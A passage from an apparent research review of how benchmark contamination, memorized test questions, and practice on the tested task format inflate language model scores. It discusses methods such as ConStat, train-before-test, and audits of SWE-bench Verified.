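The slope of the fitted line is a carry-over ratio averaged over many models. Each point gained on the old ImageNet images came with 1.11 points on the new ones (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19), and the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 was 1.69 (1.63 to 1.76). The line's constant accounts for the new images' extra difficulty, provided that difficulty lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

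A slope above 1 partly reflects the choice of scale. From AlexNet to the best ImageNet model, the carry-over ratio is 1.07 in percentage points but 0.91 in logits. Between the weakest and the best of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues highlight, it is 1.75 in points and 0.88 in logits. Later models therefore lost less only when the loss is measured in percentage points, so a little overfitting remains possible. On either scale, though, most of the progress was real. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which is good evidence that difficulty caused most of the drop.

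Unlike the image classifiers, which hadn't trained on the test images, a language model may have trained on the test questions themselves. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) applied the method to this problem with GSM1k, a set of newly written word problems in the style of GSM8K, a public benchmark of school arithmetic. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. On ImageNet, by contrast, every model's score dropped. Harder questions should lower all models' scores, so a drop in only some models suggests that their GSM8K scores were inflated.

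### ConStat and the correction for difficulty

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They use the word "contamination" for the inflation itself, whatever caused it, and not for the presence of test questions in the training data. In their definition, a model $M$ is $\delta$-contaminated on a benchmark $D$ if

$$S_D(M) - H\big(S_{D_{\text{ref}}}(M)\big) > \delta$$

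where $S_D(M)$ is its score on the benchmark and $S_{D_{\text{ref}}}(M)$ its score on a reference set, such as fresh questions. The function $H$ corrects for difficulty by converting a score on the reference set into the score one would expect on the public benchmark.

$H$ matches scores by rank. If a model beats 60% of a group of reference models on the fresh questions, it should also beat about 60% of them on the public ones, so its expected public score is the public score at that rank. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models from well-known developers, plus an imaginary one that guesses at random, and fitted a smooth curve to the matched scores. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference set, which the curve converts to an expected 37% on the public benchmark. The model actually scores 72% there, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

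To find out whether chance could produce such an excess, the test randomly redraws the reference models and the questions many times and recomputes the inflation for each draw. It redraws both because the choice of each affects the curve.

The reference set determines which kind of inflation the test can find. Reworded versions of the public questions show whether a model has memorized the exact wording. New questions of the same kind show whether it can handle only rewordings of the public questions. A different benchmark for the same skill shows whether the gains extend beyond the original benchmark, but a model without inflated scores can also look suspicious here, because no two benchmarks measure exactly the same thing.

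The researchers tested ConStat on 61 models they had deliberately contaminated by fine-tuning. It detected 89% of the cases of memorized wording and 98% of the cases in which the gain didn't carry over to new questions. The best rival methods, which rely on traces of the test questions, detected 85% and 71%, even after the researchers had tuned them on questions known to be clean. However, fine-tuning on a benchmark exposes a model heavily to its questions, and contamination would be harder to detect if those questions were only a small part of the pretraining data.

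ConStat found high inflation in the released models Yi-34b, Mistral-7b-v0.1 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 2 Instruct, and in the three models then at the top of a public leaderboard for open models. These estimates are relative to the reference group. If leaked questions had raised every reference model's score by five points, a model with the same five-point gain would show no inflation. The test therefore tends to miss inflation common to the whole field, which is the kind that matters most for forecasting the field's progress.

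### An exam date as a dividing line

One way to avoid contaminated reference models is to use models released before the questions existed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with AIME 2025, the problems of a US school mathematics contest held in February 2025. Models released before the contest can't have trained on its problems, while later ones might have. For comparison, they used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, because it was public before any of the models came out.

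The paper estimates how scores depend on training compute, and assumes that both benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve in compute. The two scores should then lie roughly on a straight line once converted to logits, which leads to this regression:

$$\text{logit}(0.01\,y_i) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(0.01\,m_i) + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{post-AIME}\} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model $i$'s percentage score on AIME 2025 and $m_i$ is its score on MATH-500. The indicator is 1 for models released after February 6, 2025, and 0 for earlier ones. If later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict, $\gamma$ is positive. The researchers kept only the 90 models in the range of MATH-500 scores where the two groups overlapped. Their estimate of $\gamma$ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

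That is weak evidence that there is no inflation. If the test was an ordinary two-sided one, a p-value of 0.15 puts the estimate about 1.4 standard errors above zero, and the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to more than twice the estimate. The result is evidence against inflation that is large compared with this margin and common to most later models. It can't exclude a modest general effect, as the researchers note, or a large effect in a few of the 90 models, which the average would not show.

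A significant shift would not have proved that the questions leaked, either. Developers might have started training their models on contest problems in the same months, or let them use more reasoning tokens, and either change could help more on AIME than on the easier MATH-500. Noise near the ceiling can also create a shift. Going from 98.2% to 99.2% on MATH-500 takes only five more correct answers but raises the logit by 0.8. Such noise flattens the fitted line, so if the later models are stronger on average, they will seem to do better on AIME than predicted. The regression could also hide the effect of a real leak if later models had seen more of MATH-500, because it would then predict AIME scores that were too high for them.

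### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks are particularly prone to leaking into training data, because their tasks often come from public code. SWE-bench Verified takes real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, whose later versions contain the official fixes. OpenAI, which selected the benchmark's 500 tasks in 2024, explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why it had stopped reporting scores. The best reported result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

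OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that wasn't in the description. For example, a solution to one task passes only if it contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other problems.

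The audit covered difficult tasks, so its 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500. If no model could legitimately pass them, the highest attainable score would be about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would have little left to gain. A forecaster who took the slowdown to mean that models had stopped improving at programming would have missed real progress.

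GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of the web framework Django. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, but this is only a rough guide to the effect of memory, because a model can sometimes guess a conventional name, and memory can also help with tasks that have no flaws.

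OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description. This shows that they had seen some of the material, but OpenAI didn't compare their scores with scores on fresh tasks of equal difficulty, so we don't know how much their scores were inflated. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real programming is stronger than the audit supports.

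Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 solutions by 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.8% of these solutions, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Raw scores therefore contain errors in both directions, and correcting only one kind would bias the result.

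OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it found fewer and milder signs of memorization there. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Meanwhile, model scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models can score above 70% because some broken tasks have lenient tests, and models can pass some of the strict tests by guessing or remembering what those tests require.

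### Altered tasks and hidden rules

Writing fresh programming tasks is expensive, so some evaluators alter existing ones instead. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE and updates the tests to match. For instance, a changed task might require lowercase filenames. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE tasks were themselves written from scratch to limit contamination.

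In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported a replication with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers suggest that the models are overfitted to the benchmark. But both models dropped by similar amounts, as the image classifiers did, and the comparison doesn't correct for difficulty. An unfamiliar requirement may make a task harder for anyone. To distinguish overfitting from added difficulty, evaluators would need to test models that had never been exposed to DeepSWE, or have skilled programmers attempt both versions. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 8.0 to 5.5 points, a carry-over ratio of 0.69, but with only 89 tasks, each of those leads has a sampling error of several points.

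The text a model writes while it works can reveal more than its score. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor K3 never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 still followed the old one. Skill would not explain this, so altering tasks in this way is much more informative than measuring a drop in the average score.

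The replication found the same difference between generations. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, and K3 did so in 1. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of the rules may be guessable. In one example, the model listed the vocal ranges that a hidden test enforces for a choral composition. Choir voices have conventional ranges, so the model could have come close without seeing the test.

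### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a more direct check on base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models produced other questions from the same test that were not in the input. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with its options and reference answer. They tested four models on 20 benchmarks.

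| Base model | HumanEval recited (%) | OpenBookQA recited (%) | GSM8K recited (%) | Average score, all questions → no credit for recited ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.2 → 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 80.0 → 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 78.0 → 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 79.9 → 78.6 |

These figures make it almost certain that several test sets were in the training data of ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In one output, ERNIE reproduced a typo from the original HumanEval. A low figure doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test questions, since it may have learned a question without being able to recite it word for word.

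The last column treats every recited question as one the model would otherwise have got wrong. The 16.6-point drop for ERNIE is therefore the most that the recited questions can have added, and is probably far too high as an estimate. On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 91.2% overall and 17.2% without credit for recited questions. About 20% of the questions were not recited, so it solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the recited ones. That difference suggests a gain of about 5 points across the benchmark, rather than the 74 implied by the adjusted score. On HumanEval, ERNIE solved all six problems that it hadn't recited. This comparison may underestimate the gain, because ERNIE probably trained on the remaining questions too. A fresh set of questions for each benchmark would give a better estimate than either calculation.

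### Gains that fresh questions cannot expose

A fresh set can match the public questions in difficulty and still miss much of what inflates a score. After Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, it did about as well on the unseen half, so an evaluator using that half as fresh questions would have found almost no inflation. But the model had generalized only shallowly, and the gain didn't extend to their control benchmark. A fresh set can also miss the effect of near-copies in the training data. If the data has a close match for every common programming exercise, it will also have one for most new exercises of the same kind.

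A small gap between public and fresh scores is therefore good evidence that a model didn't just memorize the test, but it is only weak evidence that the gain extends to other tests of the same skill. Checking that requires a control benchmark, as in ConStat's third comparison, and it is then again hard to tell whether the gain is narrow or the two tests simply differ.

### Public and private benchmarks

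If leaked questions were the main reason that scores rise, benchmarks with hidden test data should hold out longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for such a difference in 60 benchmarks and found none. They measured saturation, by which they mean that the leading models' scores have become too close to tell apart:

$$S_{\text{index}} = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

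Here $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores, and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference between them. The index approaches 1 when that difference is small relative to $SE$. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and its values were similar for public and private benchmarks.

This is weak evidence that hiding test data makes no difference. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so even a large effect could have gone unnoticed. The index also measures how close the top five models are at one moment, not how fast scores rose. If leaks had raised all five scores by ten points, the gaps between them would be the same. The index also depends heavily on how noise is estimated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so they treat MATH-500's 500 questions as about 22. This gives MATH-500 an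 index of 0.92, which they class as very high. Counting all 500 questions would give an index of about 0.14 for the same scores, which they would class as low.

The finding fits the other field-wide evidence. Most of the progress on ImageNet carried over to new images, and the AIME regression found no clear jump after the questions became public. Neither result suggests that leaked questions explain most of the rise in scores across the field, though the ImageNet models were never at risk of training on web text that contained the test. Some individual models do show large leaks, such as ERNIE and those that ConStat flagged. A forecaster would do better to correct the scores of individual models on individual benchmarks than to take the same percentage off every gain.

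We would also expect public and private benchmarks to saturate similarly if developers were training their models on large numbers of questions like those in the benchmarks. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't prevent this, because developers only need to know what kind of question to expect.

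## Practice at the type of task tested

Practice with a benchmark's question format can raise a model's score even if the model never sees a test question. Some of what the model learns is very basic. Small models, for instance, tend to pick option A whatever the question is, so they can get questions wrong that they could otherwise answer.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this kind of practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use the term for any training choice that draws on knowledge of the tasks in the test. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 mixed example requests and answers into the pretraining text. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote part of their text to look more like questions and answers. Google and Meta compared data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by their benchmark scores, which adapts a model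 to the tests even without practice questions.

They don't consider any of this cheating. People want models to answer questions, and a model that has only learned to continue web pages is badly prepared for that. They compare the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organizers didn't ban such training, and it became normal. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats "benchmark-specific training" as manipulation, but uses the term only for deliberately putting a benchmark's own datasets into the training data. Whether or not such training counts as manipulation, a forecaster needs to know how much of the gain carries over.

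### The lead of newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention this kind of practice around then. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its parameters times its training tokens, and fitted

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

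Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is compute, $r$ is the score from guessing, $c_e$ is the point on the log-compute scale where models begin to beat guessing, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems.

They then gave every model the same practice before testing it, a procedure now known as train-before-test. The models practiced on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model made three passes through each set. The older models improved a lot, some of them from the level of guessing, while the newer ones improved comparatively little. Afterward, $\theta$ was small and statistically insignificant on both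 benchmarks.

The result is much more certain for MMLU than for GSM8K. In a second analysis, which used a slightly different curve for compute, the lead that remained after equal practice was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The 95% interval for GSM8K extends to about 6 points, so up to a third of the original 19-point lead could have a cause other than practice.

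Moving the November 2023 split by two months in either direction gave similar results. So did splitting the models by training language instead of date. Models trained on English and Chinese text led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal practice removed that lead too.

The finding casts doubt on the newer models' apparent gain in efficiency, meaning their lead at equal compute. It gives no reason to doubt gains from larger training runs, because scores rose with compute both before and after the extra practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy at each level of compute with and without the newer models, and equal practice shrank the area between the two curves to about a sixth of its original size. The comparison may understate real progress, though. Many of the newer models are small and trained on far more text than the Chinchilla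 ratio recommends, which should make them less efficient per unit of compute, yet they matched the older ones.

### Recreating the lead and changing the format

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models the same kind of practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of the larger older models on the practice sets for a single pass. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had outscored the older ones. When the copies and the originals then both got further practice, the difference between them disappeared.

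They also trained a classifier to tell newer models from older ones, using only each model's compute and score. The classifier was right 65% of the time with MMLU scores and 74% with GSM8K scores. After the older models had practiced on 64,000 examples, it was right 52% and 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

The researchers also tested models on the same questions in two formats. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model sees only the question and the evaluator takes the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark in this format. When the questions were rewritten with four lettered options, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Leaked questions would probably have helped newer models in the cloze format too, so practice with lettered options is the better explanation.

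On MMLU, by contrast, the newer models' lead was no longer significant in the cloze format. The carry-over ratio from lettered MMLU to cloze MMLU is therefore close to zero, although both formats test the same facts. The newer models were mainly better at choosing a letter, and there is little sign that they knew more.

The researchers repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks, using the same practice sets. The models' scores are closer together on these benchmarks, so the table gives the original lead as a share of the gap between the best and worst models' scores.

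| Benchmark | Original lead of newer models (% of best-to-worst distance) | Part of the lead that equal practice removed | Remaining lead significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.3 | nearly all | no |
| GSM8K | 25.0 | nearly all | no |
| GPQA | 14.5 | nearly all | no |
| MuSR | 12.1 | nearly all | no |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 9.7 | 40% | no |
| MATH, hardest level | 10.0 | 33% | yes |
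| MMLU-Pro | 13.7 | 19% | yes |

The creators of a public leaderboard picked GPQA and MuSR partly because they thought models were unlikely to have seen the questions. They may have been right, but practice still affected the scores.

On MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems, most of the lead remained after practice. Newer models may be better at these tasks, or the practice may have been a poor match for them. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. Cutting MMLU-Pro to four options reduced the remaining lead from 2.4 points to 1.6, which is no longer significant. This supports the poor-match explanation, but 1.6 points is still two thirds of the 2.4-point lead, and a real improvement could account for it.

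Practice also makes small models' scores more useful for forecasting those of large models. Before practice, models started to beat guessing on MMLU at around $10^{22}$ operations of training compute. After 64,000 practice examples, older models did so at about $6 \times 10^{20}$. A straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in their scores before practice and 95% after it. Large models had seemed to gain a sudden new ability partly because small models hadn't learned the test format.

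### Equal practice on 24 benchmarks

Two benchmarks of the same skill often rank models differently, possibly because some models have had more practice than others at the type of task tested. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training sets. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 tuned models, and compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning.

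They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of models and compares their order on two benchmarks:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Average agreement across all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Leaving ties aside, two benchmarks typically ranked a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before equal practice and 88% of the time after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Among mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so even these had ranked models quite differently before equal practice.

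Equal practice also let a single combined score capture more of the variation between models. Zhang and colleagues found the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation. With equal practice, the share it accounts for rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone. This combined score also rises with pretraining compute. Much of what looks like special talent in a model, such as unusual strength on one benchmark, may therefore be a difference in preparation.

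The choice of benchmarks may inflate these figures slightly. Zhang and colleagues left out six candidates that gave odd results in fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. But the gain in agreement is so large and consistent that including them would be unlikely to reverse it.

### Practice without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training set, and the choice of a substitute can greatly affect results. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of reasoning problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

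Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages and needs only one question with a known answer. In the first stage, the model attempts that question repeatedly and is rewarded for correct answers, which teaches it what an answer should look like. The second stage uses the benchmark's own questions without their answers. The model writes 32 responses to a question and is rewarded for those that agree with the most common answer.

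Both stages can be necessary. On MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of hospital cases, a small Qwen model that skipped the first stage ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. If all responses give the same diagnosis, they all match the majority, so the model gets its full reward even if that diagnosis is wrong.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had trained further in mathematics. In published results, the tuned models led the original by 27 points on average. After every model had gone through the two stages, that lead nearly vanished, and the original overtook several of the tuned models. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's worked answers and kept a consistent lead. Learning from a stronger model can apparently add ability that a little practice can't bring out.

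The 27-point figure needs some care, because it comes from other papers and their test conditions. The problem is easiest to see in a comparison between a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a tuned version of it:

| | MATH-500, published (%) | MATH-500, after both stages (%) | OlympiadBench, published (%) | OlympiadBench, after both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
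| Tuned model | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Lead | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

The model scored 0.6% without practice and 40% after brief practice, so its initial failures were due to something other than mathematics. The tuned model's lead on MATH-500 shrank by 44 points, about 40 of which came from this improvement. The other 4 came from the tuned model's lower score, which may reflect only the different test conditions.

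Since the second stage trains on the test questions, the models might have adapted only to those questions. Wang and Heckel checked this by training on one half of MATH-500 and testing on the other, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same. The method is also faster than ordinary fine-tuning. With a very small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as a plain test, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long. The method doesn't suit programming, where agreement between answers is a poor sign that they are correct.

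### Possible leaks in the Qwen results

Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models and MATH-500, and there is good reason to think that Qwen saw MATH-500 in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word for 54.6% of them, and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

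Wu and colleagues were trying to explain why reinforcement learning had improved Qwen's scores even when the rewards were random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever produced the higher score.

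Wu and colleagues think Qwen had memorized the answers. To test this, they generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on them. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains, but evaluating long arithmetic expressions is a very different task from solving competition problems. Random rewards might help a model settle into a way of reasoning that helps with competition problems but not with arithmetic.

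Later work has not ruled out either explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B and none in the Llama and OLMo models it tested. On the other side, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) describes two kinds of logic puzzle on which uninformative rewards helped a Llama model, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can make behavior a model already has more usable. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

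If the original Qwen model had memorized MATH-500, Wang and Heckel's two stages may have taught it to recall answers. It could then catch up with the tuned models without reasoning as well as they do. Testing on a held-out half of the benchmark doesn't rule this out, because both halves would have leaked together.

Leaks can't easily explain everything, though. The tuned models' lead also shrank on a set that combined the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, and Qwen could not complete any AIME 2025 problem from its first 60%. The Llama comparison also suggests that leaks aren't the full explanation, although Wu and colleagues checked a different Llama model for leaks. They also found that format affects scores. Qwen's original models score much worse when the evaluator wraps the question in the official chat template, and much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B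 back to the level it had without the template.

So most of the 27 points probably did not come from better reasoning. It is unclear how many of those points came from familiarity with the test's format and how many from memorization. The split matters to forecasters because only familiarity with the format helps with new problems.

### Choosing pretraining text to match the tests

Practice can also come from the choice of web pages used for training. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple did this openly with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). They took more than 14,000 examples from the training sets of ten common benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and a sample of 10 million web documents. They used a model to turn both into vectors, then ranked the documents by similarity to each benchmark example. Each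 document's score was its best rank for any example. The team then trained a simple classifier to predict which documents would score in the top 10%, ran it on the whole collection, and kept the highest-rated tenth of the text.

They trained more than 500 models to measure the effect. On the ten target benchmarks, BETR had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8 to 2.8 over the best existing filters, meaning that the same improvement would otherwise take 1.8 to 2.8 times as much training compute. Copied test questions probably didn't cause this, since removing documents that shared word sequences with the tests changed the average by only 0.2 points. But that kind of removal, like Olmo 3's filter, would miss most near-copies.

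The gain did not carry over to other benchmarks. The team trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on the ten target benchmarks and on 39 others:

| How the team chose the text | Ten common benchmarks (%) | 39 other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

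Targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1 points, a carry-over ratio of about −1.2. Targeting the 39 produced a more balanced model, but it hardly beat the existing filter on either set. That filter was a strong baseline because its creators had also refined it by trial and error on benchmarks.

The trade-off is larger when the training text is chosen to match a single benchmark. In a smaller experiment, the team trained one model on text chosen to match HellaSwag and another on text chosen to match MMLU. The first scored 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The second scored 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU.

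These results come from a deliberate and rather extreme version of what developers do whenever they keep the data mixture with the best benchmark scores. They suggest that a claim such as "our new data doubles the value of each unit of compute" needs a list of the benchmarks used to measure it. If the developer also used those benchmarks to choose the data, part of the gain may not appear on other benchmarks.

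### Why developers keep practicing

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model a leaderboard as a game. Each developer has a model of fixed underlying quality and decides how much effort $e_i$ to put into practice for the benchmark. The developer's payoff is the reward for its final rank minus the cost of that effort:

$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

They look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer could do better by changing only its own effort. Imagine that the developers have settled on some pattern of practice. In an equilibrium, the ranking has to follow underlying quality, so the developer in last place gains nothing from its effort and might as well stop. The developer above can then stop too without losing its place, and so on up to the top. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody practices. It exists only if,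 for every rank $r$ below the first,

$$c(e_r^{\text{req}}) \geq R_{r-1} - R_r$$

Here $e_r^{\text{req}}$ is the effort needed to overtake the model one place higher. If overtaking takes less effort than the better rank is worth, someone will do it, the others will respond, and the contest will never reach a stable outcome. The paper's abstract describes current benchmarks this way. But the theorem gives this result only when overtaking is worth the effort, which is most likely where models score close together.

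After equal practice, a model needs more extra training to overtake another, because every model has reached the flat part of its learning curve. Chen and colleagues estimated the effect with five Qwen2.5 models on Winogrande, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell what pronouns refer to. Without equal practice, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps for every model, it would take 384,668. That last figure is extrapolated to more than 100 times the length of any training run they plotted, so it is too uncertain to treat as more than a sign that very many steps would be needed.

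The model leaves out noise in the scores and assumes that developers know the quality of each other's models. It also requires a leaderboard that can fine-tune every entry. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that ranks models this way, can do this for open models. Developers of closed models publish scores from their own tests, and a leaderboard can't change what they gain from those scores.

### How far equal practice can be trusted

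Most people use a model without fine-tuning it. For them, a better-prepared model is a better model, so Zhang and colleagues recommend equal practice as an addition to ordinary testing. As with near-copies, the preparation's value depends on how often people need the task. People rarely need a model to choose between lettered options, but many want help with arithmetic word problems.

Companies that adapt models to their own work face the opposite risk of underrating a model that lacks practice and rejecting it after the first test. On the hospital cases, Wang and Heckel's method raised MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, from 69.4% to 86%. It also brought two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to about the level of human doctors, at least when the models got all the information about a case at once.

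Equal practice might also teach the skill it is supposed to control for. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems presumably teaches a model some mathematics. The older models may have caught up on GSM8K by learning mathematics that the newer ones had already learned. In that case, the 19-point lead was a real difference in skill, though easy to remove. The objection is weaker for MMLU. According to Wang and Heckel, its practice set consists largely of reading comprehension, which can't teach a model much college chemistry.

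Zhang and colleagues have further evidence that practice mostly reveals existing differences between models. They measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Among base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. Since this order existed before the models practiced on test tasks, the practice can't have created it. For models already trained to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51, perhaps because that training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

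The evidence comes from small models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. The strongest models of 2026 have no trouble with lettered multiple-choice options, so practice with that format can explain little of their recent gains. Those gains may come more from practice with longer tasks, such as repairing software until it passes a set of tests. That skill is closer to real work, but none of these experiments measured how well it carries over to such work.

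In the older results, models that had already practiced gained little from more of the same, which suggests that practice tends to raise scores once and then stop helping. As with better prompts, a forecaster should count that rise only once. A new type of benchmark gives developers something new to practice, so rapid gains in its first year may overstate the pace that follows.

Outsiders can rarely check this for closed models, because many developers don't let others fine-tune them freely. An evaluator can still put a few solved examples in the prompt, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard as a weaker form of the same preparation. It was too weak for the models in their study. They gave every model five solved examples with each question, and the newer ones still led by 7 and 19 points.

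## Prompts and inference budgets

The prompt and the number of tokens a model may use can each change its score a great deal, even if a prompt can't fully make up for missing practice. Neither changes the model's parameters, so evaluators can isolate each one's effect by running the same model repeatedly and changing one setting at a time.

### How wording and format move a score

In a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can label the options with letters or numbers, show some solved examples first, separate those examples with commas or line breaks, and ask for the answer alone or after an explanation. A program then extracts the answer from the response. If the correct option is C and the program searches for "Answer: C", a model that writes "the third option is correct" gets no credit.

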